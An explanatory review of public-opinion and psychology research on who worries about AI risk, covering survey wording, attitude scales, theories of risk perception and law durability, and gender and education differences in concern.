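# What predicts individual and national differences in concern about AI risk

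## What counts as concern about AI, and how it is measured

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to computer systems that do work people would expect to need human intelligence, such as writing, translating or recognising faces. Some people expect AI to bring better medicine and less drudgery, others expect lost jobs, surveillance or machines that nobody can control, and many expect both. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (2025), a review of mostly American and European surveys by Dreksler, Law and colleagues, found that people in China and India are often more optimistic about AI than people in the United States or Britain.

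Pollsters, psychologists and political scientists have tried to work out who worries about AI and why. Part of their interest is practical, because governments have begun to pass AI safety laws, and laws with lasting public support may be harder to repeal. Their findings depend a good deal on whom they ask and how they word the questions.

### Three attitudes that can go together

Concern is a reported worry that AI will harm oneself or society, or threaten human survival. Acceptance is willingness to use AI or to let it take on a given role. Demand for regulation is support for rules on AI.

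Enthusiasm for AI, worry about it, and support for restraining it are separate attitudes, and plenty of people combine them without contradiction. A nurse might dictate her notes to an AI system every shift and hate to give it up. She might also worry that scammers will clone her mother's voice, and want the government to test new systems before companies release them.

Quinnipiac University surveyed 1,397 American adults by telephone in March 2026 for *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It found that 80% were very or somewhat concerned about AI and 35% were very or somewhat excited, according to Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction*. Those shares add up to 115%, so at least 15% of adults must have been both concerned and excited.

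Acceptance of AI includes both willingness to use it and willingness to let it make decisions, and a person can have the first without the second. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 72% of US adults have used at least one major AI tool and 27% use one every day, but fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision, without human supervision, on hiring, loans, parole or priority for a medical procedure.

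In a Fox News poll, 77% of registered voters thought it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation (Balara, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, 2026). That is far more than the share who oppose AI outright in most polls. The gap existed before ChatGPT. In a 2019 US survey, 82% wanted AI to be carefully managed, while 42% supported AI and 22% opposed it (Schepman and Rodway, *Initial validation of the General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale*).

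### Worry about what?

People who say they are concerned about AI may be worried about jobs, misuse or loss of control. Misuse means people doing harm with AI through fraud, propaganda, surveillance or weapons. Loss of control means AI systems acting in ways that people cannot correct, in the worst case to the point of human extinction. A law against deepfakes (fabricated video or audio of real people) does not help a translator who is out of work, so we cannot tell what someone would like done just from knowing that they are "concerned about AI".

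In October 2025, Travis M.'s *Study Report*, written for the website Clearer Thinking, had 403 Americans rate sixteen separate worries about AI. The top three were all forms of misuse: misinformation, scams and authoritarian control. Job losses came fourth. The possibility of AI systems themselves suffering came last by a wide margin and was the only item with an average below "somewhat concerned".

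The same participants worried more for society than for themselves. For society, 55% chose one of the two highest levels of concern, compared with 35% for their own lives. Only 2.4% were more worried for themselves. Quinnipiac's polling found the same split for jobs, with 70% expecting AI to reduce job opportunities in general and 30% fearing for their own jobs, as reported in Government Technology's *How many Americans are worried that AI will make their jobs obsolete?*. The same people will therefore report very different amounts of job worry depending on whether a survey question is about "the economy" or "your job."

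Concern about extinction is the hardest to measure. When Quinnipiac asked in September 2026 about the possibility that future AI systems could threaten human survival, 38% of Americans were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. Max Roser, founder of the research publication Our World in Data, reads this as 73% believing that the risk exists (Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*). That seems fair, but the answers don't show how likely people think the threat is. Someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand and someone who puts it at one in three could both honestly answer "somewhat concerned". Respondents also had nothing to weigh the worry against.

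### How the question changes the answer

Roser compared five American surveys from 2026 to see how much the wording mattered. The table shows three of the results alongside Quinnipiac's separate ratings of concern and excitement.

| Format | Survey and subject | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with a middle answer | Pew, June: feelings about the increased use of AI in daily life | 52% more concerned than excited, 9% more excited than concerned, 37% both equally | Roser |
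| Harm against good | Quinnipiac, March: effect of AI on day-to-day life | 55% more harm, 34% more good | Roser |
| Good-to-bad scale | Ipsos, October: effect of AI on society | 17% "extremely bad", 2% "extremely good" | Roser |
| Separate ratings | Quinnipiac, March: concern and excitement, one at a time | 80% concerned, 35% excited | Texas Scorecard |

The negative shares in the first two rows are similar, at 52% for Pew and 55% for Quinnipiac, but Quinnipiac's positive share is nearly four times Pew's. Pew found almost six negative answers for every positive one, while Quinnipiac found about 1.6. Pew's question offers a middle answer and Quinnipiac's does not. Gallup's question also offers one, and it likewise found only 9% positive. Many people with mildly favourable views seem to choose the middle answer when they can and "more good" when they can't.

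The comparison is only suggestive, because the two questions differ in more than the middle answer. Pew asks about feelings, while Quinnipiac asks about effects. A clean test would ask two random halves of a single sample the same question and offer the middle answer to only one half. Responses also vary by subject, as Quinnipiac's respondents saw more harm than good from AI in daily life and education but were split over health care.

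Pew's middle group, "both equally", also combines people like our nurse, who is very worried and very keen, with people who have hardly thought about AI. Separate ratings can tell them apart, which is why excitement is 35% in the last row and 9% in the first.

Even so, all five surveys found more Americans negative than positive about AI. As recently as January 2025, Dreksler and colleagues had found mixed evidence in American and British surveys on which side was larger. It is safe to say that American opinion in 2026 leans negative, but any figure for how much needs to be quoted with the survey question.

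Dreksler and colleagues examined a database of about 1,800 survey questions asked between 2014 and 2023 and found that the vast majority concerned what people think about AI, rather than how they feel about it or how they act. They point out that what people think about AI differs from how they feel about it, and that neither translates directly into how they act.

### Correlation, coefficients and variance explained

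Most of the evidence on who worries about AI uses three statistics. The following example, with invented numbers, introduces all three. Suppose a researcher asks 1,000 people how worried they are about AI, from 0 to 10, and also records their age and how much they distrust large companies.

A correlation, written *r*, measures how closely two things move together. It runs from −1 (one rises exactly as the other falls) through 0 (no straight-line relationship) to 1 (they rise in step). In the invented data, distrust and worry correlate at 0.40, age and worry at 0.20, and age and distrust at 0.50. Older people tend to be both more worried and more distrustful, so the 0.20 correlation alone doesn't show whether worry is related to age itself or only to distrust.

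A regression answers that by estimating each predictor's association with worry while holding the other fixed. The result is a standardised coefficient, written β: how many standard deviations the attitude shifts when a predictor rises by one standard deviation. (A standard deviation is, roughly, the typical distance of people from the average.) With two predictors the arithmetic is short:

- Distrust: β = (0.40 − 0.20 × 0.50) / (1 − 0.50²) = 0.40
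- Age: β = (0.20 − 0.40 × 0.50) / (1 − 0.50²) = 0

If the standard deviation of worry is 2 points, someone one standard deviation more distrustful than another person of the same age reports 0.8 points more worry on average. Age no longer predicts worry once the regression includes distrust, but it may still matter, since growing older could make people more distrustful and distrust could make them worry. Worry about AI could also make people distrust the companies that build it. The regression fits either explanation, so "predictor" here means only a statistical association.

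Variance explained, or R², is the share of the differences between people that the predictors together account for. Here it is 0.16, or 16%, and the other 84% comes from factors the researcher did not measure or from chance. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 63 of every 100 people with above-average distrust would also have above-average worry.

Even real predictors of people's views on AI can be nearly useless for guessing what any one person thinks, because they often explain little of the difference between people. In Travis M.'s study, twelve demographic and political traits together explained 8% of the differences in overall concern. In *Attitudes towards AI* (Stein, Messingschlager and colleagues, 2024), eleven predictors, including personality traits, explained 14% of the differences in attitude.

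### The psychological scales

Psychologists prefer to ask many questions and combine the answers, because the quirks of any one wording then tend to average out. In the four questionnaires that matter most for what follows, people rate how much they agree with each statement in a list.

| Scale | Statements | Content | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAAIS (General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale) | 20 | Usefulness and excitement; dangers, errors, spying, discomfort | Two: positive and negative |
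| ATAI (Attitude towards Artificial Intelligence) | 5 | Trust and benefit; fear, job losses, destruction of humankind | Two: acceptance and fear |
| AI Anxiety Scale | 21 | Learning to use AI, job replacement, misuse and malfunction, humanlike machines | Four, or one total |
| ATTARI-12 | 12 | Thoughts, feelings and intended behaviour, half of them favourable and half unfavourable | One |

None of the four covers demand for regulation, and they also combine worries that the polls measure separately. The three ATAI fear statements, listed in full in *The darker side of positive AI attitudes*, are that the respondent fears AI, that AI "will destroy humankind", and that many people will lose their jobs to it. Someone who expects to lose their job can therefore get the same score as someone who expects human extinction.

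Scores on the negative subscale of the GAAIS are easy to misread. Astrid Schepman and Paul Rodway of the University of Chester, who created the scale, reverse the scoring of its negative statements, so a high score on that subscale means less worry about AI.

Researchers disagree about whether fear and acceptance of AI are two separate dimensions or opposite ends of one. Schepman and Rodway (2022) gave their General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale (GAAIS) to 304 British adults and found that a model with two dimensions fitted the answers much better than a model with one. With the negative items reverse-scored, the positive and negative halves of the scale correlated at about 0.40, whereas the correlation should be close to 1 if fear were just the absence of enthusiasm.

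*Spanish Adaptation and Validation of the General Attitudes Towards Artificial Intelligence Scale* (Arees, Guntín and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from 644 people in Spain. On an index of fit where 1 is perfect and anything above 0.90 counts as good, a model with one dimension scored 0.63 and a model with two scored 0.85. The two-dimensional model reached 0.93 only after the researchers dropped four statements and loosened the model slightly.

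Stein and colleagues, who built the ATTARI-12, argue instead that acceptance and fear are opposite ends of the same spectrum. Yet in their test on 490 Americans, a model with a single dimension also fitted poorly, at 0.85 on the same index. When they added a component for the negative wording of half the statements, the fit rose to 0.98. The general attitude accounted for 79% of the variation that the statements shared, and wording for the remaining 21%.

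Both camps find that people's answers to favourable statements do not simply mirror their answers to unfavourable ones, but they disagree about why. One possible explanation is acquiescence, the tendency to agree with survey statements whatever they say. People with this tendency will endorse both "AI is exciting" and "AI is dangerous", and enough of them in a sample will make enthusiasm and fear look unrelated even if everyone else treats them as opposites. The ATTARI-12 has equal numbers of favourable and unfavourable statements so that acquiescence cancels out of the total score.

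The best test of whether positive and negative attitudes are separate dimensions is whether they have different predictors. Krägeloh, Melekhov and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Attitudes Inventory (AIAI)*, tested 604 Americans on their own scale and found a correlation of only −0.29 between positive and negative attitudes. People with more education were more positive but no less negative. This supports two dimensions, because a tendency to agree with statements regardless of content would not readily produce that pattern. Depression, anxiety and stress were each associated with higher scores on both positive and negative attitudes, but this is weaker evidence, because distressed people may feel more strongly in both directions or may only agree with more statements.

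On balance, two scores seem better than one, if only because a researcher can combine two scores later but cannot split a single score. The field is largely undecided. Olpak (2026), in *Contemporary AI attitude scale research*, reviewed 51 studies of AI attitude scales and counted 22 with two dimensions, 9 with one and 20 with three or more. He also found that scales with the same number of dimensions often measured different things.

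The sixteen worries in the Clearer Thinking study all tended to rise and fall together, with an average correlation of 0.48, so it makes sense to speak of a person's general level of concern. This finding is sometimes confused with this dispute, but it doesn't show how worry relates to enthusiasm.

### Who answers, and who agrees

In a probability sample, nearly everyone in the population has a known chance of selection. Roser used only surveys with probability samples. Quinnipiac dialled random telephone numbers, and the other four pollsters used panels that they or their suppliers had recruited at random, mostly by post. An opt-in panel is a pool of volunteers who answer online surveys, usually for small payments. Pollsters then weight the answers, counting some people more heavily than others, so that the sample resembles the population in traits such as age, sex and education.

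Weighting can only correct for what the pollster has measured. People who sign up to answer questions online may well be more at ease with computers than other people of the same age and schooling, which would bias a survey about AI. Some volunteers also click through without reading. Roser gives the example of an opt-in poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew put the same question to a probability sample, 3% agreed.

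Nearly all the psychological studies above relied on volunteers. Stein and colleagues recruited 601 people for their first study through Amazon's online piecework marketplace and excluded 111, most for failing an attention check. Arees and colleagues spread their questionnaire through social networks, and 65% of respondents had been to university. Such samples are poor for estimating how many people in a country are worried but better for finding which traits go with worry, though careless answers can distort those findings too.

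Acquiescence causes more trouble when researchers compare countries, because the habit of agreeing is stronger in some countries than in others. Suppose a survey asks people in thirty countries whether they agree that AI products make them nervous, and whether they agree that these products have more benefits than drawbacks. A country where people tend to agree will look unusually nervous and unusually hopeful. Some countries may really be both, but testing this requires questions that do not ask for agreement, or pairs of statements with opposite meanings.

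Even perfectly accurate national averages would not show which individuals worry. Suppose there are two more invented countries. In the first, 70% of people use AI, and 50% of users and 60% of non-users worry. In the second, 30% use AI, and 20% of users and 30% of non-users worry. Users worry less than non-users in both countries, but the country with more users has more worry overall, at 53% compared with 27%. Anyone who saw only the national figures would wrongly conclude that using AI makes people worry. Something else about the first country, perhaps its newspapers or its job market, raises worry among both users and non-users.

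The ecological fallacy is the mistake of drawing conclusions about individuals from group averages. It is easy to make with measures of national culture. If people in individualistic countries turned out to worry more about AI, it would not follow that individualistic people do.

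## Theories of who worries about new technology and when opinion sustains a law

Most theories about who fears new technology predate public debate about AI. Several grew out of disputes over nuclear power and pollution in the 1970s and 1980s, and one came from research on why office workers refused to use new software. A survey result can often fit two or three of these theories, so it helps to know where their predictions differ.

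### Dread and the unknown

Experts tend to judge a hazard by how many people it kills in a year. The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues showed that most people use other standards. Slovic's *Perception of Risk* (1987) reports how different groups ranked thirty activities and technologies by riskiness. College students and members of the League of Women Voters both ranked nuclear power first, while experts ranked it twentieth and motor vehicles first.

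To find out why, the researchers asked people to rate hazards on qualities such as whether exposure is voluntary and whether the harm is immediate. The ratings mostly fell along two dimensions, dread and the unknown. A hazard scores high on dread if it seems uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal and unfair in whom it hurts. It scores high on the unknown if it seems new, invisible, slow to show its effects and poorly understood. Dread mattered more than the unknown. People thought hazards that scored higher on dread were riskier, and they wanted the government to regulate them more strictly.

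Many people see AI as new and hard to control, so this theory predicts that they will worry about it even before it has killed many people. It also predicts that if two people think AI is equally likely to cause harm, but only one thinks nobody could stop the harm once it started, that person will worry more and want stricter rules.

Slovic mostly compared averages across people, though, so his results explain why nuclear power frightens the public more than X-rays do, but not why it frightens one person more than another.

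### Choosing dangers to fit a way of life

In *Risk and Culture* (1982), the British anthropologist Mary Douglas and the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky asked how people decide which dangers to guard against when nobody can attend to them all. One of their examples, retold in The New York Review of Books, was a people in Zaire who lived with fever, leprosy, ulcers and parasites but singled out only three dangers for concern: lightning, barrenness and bronchitis. They argued that groups pick out the dangers they can blame on conduct they already condemn, and that worrying about those dangers helps hold the group together.

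Kahan's *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk* describes the two dimensions that Douglas used to classify ways of life. "Group" is how much people depend on one another, from individualists who expect everyone to fend for themselves to communitarians who value solidarity. "Grid" is how far rank, sex, age or family decides what a person may do, from hierarchical to egalitarian. The theory predicts that individualists will play down the dangers of industry because admitting them would invite restrictions on business. People who favour hierarchy should do the same, because warnings about those dangers imply that the people in charge are incompetent. Egalitarians and communitarians, who tend to see business as a source of inequality and selfishness, should readily believe the warnings.

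Early tests used a separate questionnaire scale for each worldview, and some people scored high on both hierarchy and egalitarianism. The theory makes no definite prediction about such people. Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, and his collaborators instead placed each person at a single point on each dimension. Douglas and Wildavsky had held that people believe in certain dangers because those beliefs sustain their way of life. Kahan's version, cultural cognition, explains the beliefs through individual psychology. People find it easier to believe that conduct they admire is safe than that it is dangerous.

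*The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions* (Kahan, Braman and colleagues, 2008) tested this on a technology that most Americans had barely heard of. About 1,500 people read only a neutral definition of nanotechnology, while about 350 others also read one paragraph on its benefits and one on its risks. Everyone then rated the balance of risk and benefit from 1 to 4, with higher scores meaning more benefit. The extra information barely changed the overall average (2.66 without it, 2.65 with it), but it pushed two cultural groups apart. Hierarchical individualists averaged 2.65 without the information and 2.81 with it, while egalitarian communitarians averaged 2.73 without it and 2.57 with it.

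The shifts are small, and the researchers used one-tailed tests, which make it easier for a difference in the predicted direction to count as significant. The result on familiarity may matter more for AI. Among people who had read only the definition, 81% of those already familiar with nanotechnology thought its benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 47% of the rest. The familiar group also worried less about mad cow disease and private gun ownership, which knowing about nanotechnology can hardly explain. The gap may therefore exist because people who are relaxed about risk in general are more inclined to read about new technology, and not because people warm to a technology as they learn about it, an idea that *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009) calls the "familiarity hypothesis". People who use AI and don't worry about it may likewise be relaxed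 about risk in general.

Cultural cognition theory predicts that egalitarian communitarians will worry more about AI than hierarchical individualists will, and that the gap will be widest among people who know the most about it.

Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026), in *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, report evidence for cultural theory from a Pew survey of 5,255 American adults, but the evidence is weak. They sorted respondents into four groups by their views on AI and found that the groups more concerned about AI also saw speeding, drunk driving and other road hazards as bigger problems. Cultural theory predicts that people will fear some dangers and dismiss others. People who worry about both AI and speeding may simply worry more in general, or may tend to choose the gloomier answer in surveys.

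Cultural cognition is also a theory about disagreements within a country. Kahan developed its scales on Americans and suspects that the scales would work poorly in translation. His "individualism" is largely a dislike of government interference, so it differs from the individualism that researchers use to compare national cultures.

### Usefulness and self-interest

According to the technology acceptance model, people take up a computer program if they think it will help them and won't be hard to use. Davis (1989) tested this in *Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Ease of Use, and User Acceptance of Information Technology*. In two studies with 152 users, perceived usefulness correlated with current use at 0.63 and with expected future use at 0.85, compared with 0.45 and 0.59 for perceived ease of use. Davis's regressions suggested that ease matters partly because people find an easy program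 more useful. *User Acceptance of Computer Technology* (1989) followed users for 14 weeks. By the end, perceived usefulness explained more than half of the variance in their intentions to use the program, and the small effect of ease had faded.

This theory explains only people's acceptance of technology for their own use. It predicts that people who find AI useful will use it more, but gives no reason to expect them to oppose regulation. Using surveys from 2021, O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues found in *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (2023) that perceived benefit was associated with support for using AI but not with support for governing it.

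Self-interest theories predict that people will worry about AI if it threatens their income. Workers whose tasks AI can already do should worry more than other workers of the same age, education and politics. But it is hard to predict who stands to lose. An accountant whose software does half her work might lose her job, or she might take on twice as many clients and earn more. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues also point to mixed evidence from earlier research: self-interest seems to affect support for some AI technologies but doesn't always outweigh people's values and feelings.

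### Following the party

Most people have little time to study AI policy, but they can adopt the position of a party they trust. A party cue is a signal from a party or its leaders about what supporters should think. Cues are hard to study outside the laboratory because parties seldom change position on big issues, and when they do, researchers usually start collecting data too late.

Slothuus and Bisgaard (2021), in *How Political Parties Shape Public Opinion in the Real World*, surveyed the same Danes five times in 2010 and 2011. During that period, major parties, including the prime minister's, unexpectedly proposed to halve a widely used unemployment insurance programme and later to abolish a popular early retirement scheme. Supporters of those parties moved about 15 percentage points towards the new policy, compared with similar people whose party had not changed its position. Many went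 from opposing the cuts to supporting them, although the cuts could cost people money, which is also hard for self-interest theories to explain.

Voters don't always adopt their party's position. *Do voters follow?* reports a four-wave survey from Norway, where the government proposed a ban on street begging in 2014. Party cues had only modest effects, and when one party changed its position on this highly salient issue, its voters did not automatically change theirs. Perhaps people had firmer views about begging than about the details of unemployment insurance. If so, party cues should strongly affect opinion on AI policies, which are new and technical.

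Party-cue theory predicts that supporters of different parties will follow their leaders' positions, so the differences between them can reverse when the leaders switch sides. Cultural cognition theory attributes these differences to people's worldviews, which change slowly. If supporters of two parties swapped positions on AI regulation within a year of their leaders doing so, worldviews would be an unlikely explanation.

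### When public support protects a law

A popular law can still be easy to repeal. Its political durability, meaning whether it survives changes of government, lobbying and shifts in public attention, depends on several conditions besides the level of public support.

Whether public opinion sustains a law depends partly on salience, or how much an issue weighs with people when they vote or name the country's problems. A politician who weakens a law that 75% of people support takes little risk if hardly any of them will notice. Pepper Culpepper argued in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) that business lobbies tend to win when voters are paying little attention. If the same holds for AI, governments will weaken safety laws more often when AI is out of the news, even if support for the laws hasn't changed.

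Passing a law can itself reduce the demand for more. Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, compared the public to a device that calls for heat when a room is too cold and stops once it is warm enough. In his model,

*R* = *P\** − *P*

where *P\** is the amount of policy the public wants, *P* is the amount it has, and *R* is its demand for more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people want AI regulation at level 7 and have it at level 2. Demand is 5. If a new law raises regulation to 5, demand drops to 2, although people want exactly as much regulation as before. If the law had gone to 8, demand would be −1 and people would want some of it undone.

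Wlezien tested the model on American surveys that asked whether the government was spending too much, too little or about the right amount on defence and five social programmes. Public demand for more spending fell when Congress appropriated more money and rose when it appropriated less. *The thermostatic model of responsiveness in the American States* (Pacheco, 2013) found a similar pattern for state spending on education and welfare, but the pattern depended on how salient the issue was.

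Falling demand after an AI law should therefore not be read as a backlash. In the first example above, people would still object to repeal if they noticed it, because it would take them back to level 2. In the Niskanen Center's *How Does the Public Move Right When Policy Moves Left?* (2022), Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien explain that the public learns the direction of policy largely from news coverage. This works well for budgets because everyone can understand "more" and "less", but it is harder to tell from a headline whether a change to AI reporting rules makes them stricter.

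Atkinson, Coggins, Stimson and Baumgartner argue in *The Dynamics of Public Opinion* that the thermostatic model fits issues that divide the parties, but that opinion follows other patterns on nonpartisan issues and on issues where social values are shifting. The prediction for AI is that a well-publicised law will reduce the share of people who want more regulation without reducing concern, and that the drop will be clearest where the parties disagree.

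Agreement across parties helps a law last because no party takes office having promised to repeal it, and voters get no cue from their party to oppose it. Rune Slothuus made the point about cues in Aarhus BSS's *When parties change their position, voters follow*, contrasting Denmark's broad agreement on coronavirus measures with the split between American parties. Without such agreement, public support may protect a law less than polls suggest. Nemčok and colleagues (2025) argue that if voters adopt their party's new position on welfare cuts, they have no reason to punish the party for making them. Supporters of an AI law might likewise drop it when their party does. Laws passed with votes from all the main parties should therefore outlast equally popular laws passed by one side.

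Laws can also create their own defenders, a process political scientists call policy feedback, which Paul Pierson described in *When Effect Becomes Cause* (1993). Retired Americans, for example, receive a pension payment every month, know where it comes from and vote against politicians who threaten it. AI safety laws are less likely to gain defenders this way, because their main benefit is preventing disasters and people can't identify the ones they were spared, while the companies that bear the costs know exactly what they are paying. A safety law should last longer if it gives some organised group a stake in keeping it, such as auditing firms that earn fees from it or developers that have already paid to comply and don't want competitors exempted.

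Finally, repeal is harder when more people can block it. In *Veto Players* (2002), George Tsebelis defines veto players as the individuals and bodies that must agree to a change of policy, such as a president, a second chamber or a coalition partner. Policy is harder to change when there are more of them and when they disagree more. AI laws should therefore be harder both to repeal and to pass in countries with many veto players.

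### Nuclear power after Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami disabled the cooling systems at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. Within four months Germany had decided to close all its reactors, while France has since closed two of the 58 it had then.

Opposition to building new nuclear reactors rose by 17 percentage points in both Germany and France between 2005 and late 2011, according to GlobeScan polls for the BBC. It went from 73% to 90% in Germany and from 66% to 83% in France. These figures include people who were content to keep the existing reactors, and Germans may have been keener to close theirs. Still, large majorities in both countries opposed new reactors, and only the German government chose to shut the industry down.

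Concern does explain the timing in Germany. In late 2010 Chancellor Angela Merkel's centre-right coalition extended the lives of the country's reactors by an average of 12 years. Three days after the Fukushima accident, Merkel suspended the extension. Germany's reactors had not changed, but an election was two weeks away in Baden-Württemberg, which her Christian Democrats had governed for almost six decades. They lost, and the state got Germany's first Green premier. In June 2011 the federal parliament voted 513 to 79 to close every reactor by the end of 2022.

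Parties and institutions better explain why the same worry led to different policies. Proportional representation had given the German Greens seats in parliament since 1983, and they had governed with the Social Democrats from 1998 to 2005. That government had passed a nuclear phase-out law in 2002, so Merkel could return to an existing plan. It had also guaranteed prices for renewable electricity, which gave farmers, manufacturers and homeowners with solar panels an interest in the change. Nuclear power supplied less than a quarter of Germany's electricity.

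In France, nuclear power supplied about three-quarters of electricity. The main parties of left and right had both backed it for decades, the state owned most of the company that ran the reactors, and an electoral system that favours large parties left the Greens dependent on the Socialists. Concern still had some effect. The Socialists agreed with the Greens to reduce nuclear power's share of electricity, and a 2015 law set a target of 50% by 2025. A later government moved the date to 2035, and in 2023 parliament dropped the target. The law had left most of the reactor closures until years later, and the company and its unions had strong reasons to oppose them.

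German opinion later turned against closing the country's reactors, a policy that majority support had produced. In April 2023, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine had driven up energy prices, a poll for the broadcaster ARD found that 59% thought the closure was wrong and 34% thought it was right. The last three reactors closed that month anyway. The Greens were in the governing coalition and could block a longer reprieve, and the operators had spent years preparing to shut down.

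A comparison of two countries can't establish which of these differences mattered most. Reactor closures are also an imperfect guide to whether an AI law would last, because restarting a closed reactor takes years and a great deal of money, while a parliament can repeal a law quickly if it has the votes.

### The predictions side by side

| Theory or condition | Main cause | Prediction about AI |
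|---|---|---|
| Dread and the unknown | Qualities of the hazard | People who think AI is uncontrollable worry more, even if they think harm no more likely |
| Cultural cognition | Worldview | Egalitarian communitarians worry more than hierarchical individualists, most of all among the well informed |
| Technology acceptance | Usefulness and ease | Finding AI useful predicts using it, but not opposing regulation |
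| Self-interest | Threat to income | Workers whose tasks AI can do worry more than similar workers elsewhere |
| Party cues | Leaders' positions | Party gaps follow leaders and can reverse |
| Salience | Public attention | Governments weaken AI laws more often when AI is out of the news |
| Thermostatic opinion | Policy already in place | Demand for more rules falls after a well-publicised law, while concern persists |
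| Agreement across parties | No cue to oppose | Laws backed by all main parties outlast equally popular laws passed by one side |
| Policy feedback | Organised beneficiaries | AI laws last longer if some group profits from keeping them |
| Veto players | Number of actors able to block change | More veto players make AI laws harder to repeal and harder to pass |

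## National surveys: gender, education, work and use of AI

In most surveys of adults, women are somewhat more worried about AI than men are. Education, income and occupation are less consistently linked to worry, partly because graduates use AI more than other people and do more of the work it can take over.

### Women and men

In *Explaining women's skepticism toward artificial intelligence* (PNAS Nexus, January 2026), Sophie Borwein, Beatrice Magistro and three colleagues tried to explain why women are more skeptical of AI than men. According to Caltech, YouGov collected their data from its opt-in panel in November 2023, when ChatGPT was a year old.

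A survey asked 3,049 Americans and Canadians whether the potential risks of generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like) outweigh its benefits for themselves and their communities. Respondents rated their agreement from 0 to 10, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Women think artificial intelligence is riskier than men do, study finds*. Women averaged 4.87 and men 4.38, NDTV reports.

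The gap between women's and men's average ratings is 0.49 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Northeastern Global News' *Faced with uncertainty, women are more skeptical of AI than men* describes women as "about 11% more likely" to think the risks outweigh the benefits, but this is a misreading. Women's average rating is 11% higher than men's, which doesn't mean that 11% more women hold the view. Both averages are below the midpoint of 5, so both groups leaned slightly against the statement. If the ratings followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, a reasonable assumption for such a scale, a randomly chosen woman would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen man about 56% of the time. Magistro compares the gap to the one over international trade, where women have long been more protectionist than men.

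The researchers suspected that women dislike risk more than men in general and that AI puts women's jobs at more risk. To measure risk aversion, they asked people to choose between a guaranteed $1,000 and a 50% chance of $2,000, which are worth the same on average, and classed those who took the sure money as risk-averse. To measure the risk to jobs, Hedrih (2026) reports in *Women perceive AI as riskier than men do, study finds*, they used education and occupational field as proxies for exposure to AI. This measure is rough, since two people with the same degree in the same field can do quite different work.

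Women were more risk-averse and more exposed, and the researchers concluded that both differences contribute to the gap. But exposure can't be the whole explanation, because women saw more risk than men whether AI was likely to complement their jobs or to automate them (Fortune, 2026).

The study also included an experiment in which participants read about a company adopting generative AI. The researchers varied the probability that this would be good for its workforce overall. As that probability fell, women's support for the decision dropped faster than men's. When job gains were certain, women and men were about equally supportive.

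Magistro attributes the gap to aversion to uncertainty, but the experiment doesn't fully separate that from concern for the workers. The two options in the lottery question differ only in how certain they are. In the company scenario, a lower chance of job gains means more uncertainty but is also worse for the workers. Women's support would therefore fall faster than men's if they disliked uncertainty more or if they cared more about what happens to the workers.

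Some of the gender gap may be doubt about the benefits of AI more than fear of the risks. When the researchers asked people to describe the benefits in their own words, women were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely than men to say they didn't know, and another 2 to 3 points more likely to be unsure or to say there were none.

The gender gap dates back to at least 2021 and extends beyond North America. In 2021, *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* reported that men saw less risk than women in driverless cars, in AI medical diagnosis and in AI generally. Russo, Romano and colleagues (2025), in *Gender differences in artificial intelligence*, gave the AI Anxiety Scale to 335 adults in Italy. On a scale from 1 to 7, women averaged 4.00 and men 3.52, and gender accounted for about 4% of the variance in anxiety. The participants were volunteers with an average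 age of 30, so they are not representative of Italians as a whole.

The Italian study also found that men and women who were anxious about AI had similar scores for positive attitudes towards it. After allowing for age, AI use and self-rated knowledge, its regression implies that women scored about 0.45 points lower than men on a five-point scale among people with low anxiety (a score of 2), and that there was no difference at an anxiety score of 5.

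Women worry more than men about some aspects of AI and less about others. *The social anatomy of AI anxiety* compared men and women on nine scales in a sample of 1,151 participants. Women scored higher on fear of a machine revolt (3.10 vs. 2.95), but men scored higher on fear of AI replacing them at work (2.95 vs. 2.83) and on anxiety about interacting with AI. Four of the nine scales showed no significant difference.

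### Education and fear for jobs

If worry about AI came mostly from ignorance, graduates should worry less than other people. Recent American surveys suggest otherwise.

Ipsos (2026) surveyed a probability sample of 4,531 adults for Reuters on 3–8 June 2026. It found that 53% were very or somewhat concerned that AI would put them or someone in their household out of work, while 75% were concerned that it would eliminate jobs in some professions. Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026) reports that the household worry was spread fairly evenly by education, age and gender. Yet 50% of graduates said they used AI regularly, compared with 34% of people without degrees. The question's wording may help explain why men and women were similarly worried, because a husband and wife would both be answering about the same two jobs.

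Another large survey found that the most educated people worry more. YouGov surveyed 51,993 people aged 16 and over in November and December 2025 for Anthropic (2026), which makes the AI system Claude. It found that 64% were at least somewhat worried about AI causing job losses, and that this share was nearly 10 percentage points higher among people with postgraduate degrees than among those with at most a high school education.

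The two results don't necessarily conflict. Anthropic asked about job loss as one of twenty possible harms, so a lawyer with a secure position could have had paralegals' jobs in mind, whereas Ipsos asked about the respondent's own household. Anthropic also compared the most and least educated respondents, and a difference is easier to see between those groups than between graduates and everyone else. The Ipsos result is better evidence about fear of losing one's own income, because its question was more specific and its sample was random. Neither survey supports the idea that education reduces worry about job loss.

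More educated people tend to be more hopeful about AI. In Ipsos' *American workers assess AI impact* (2026), a June poll of 1,533 adults, nearly half of workers with degrees thought AI would help them with their work and improve their job, compared with one in five of those with a high school education or less. The questionnaire study by Krägeloh and colleagues also found that more educated people were more enthusiastic about AI but no less worried.

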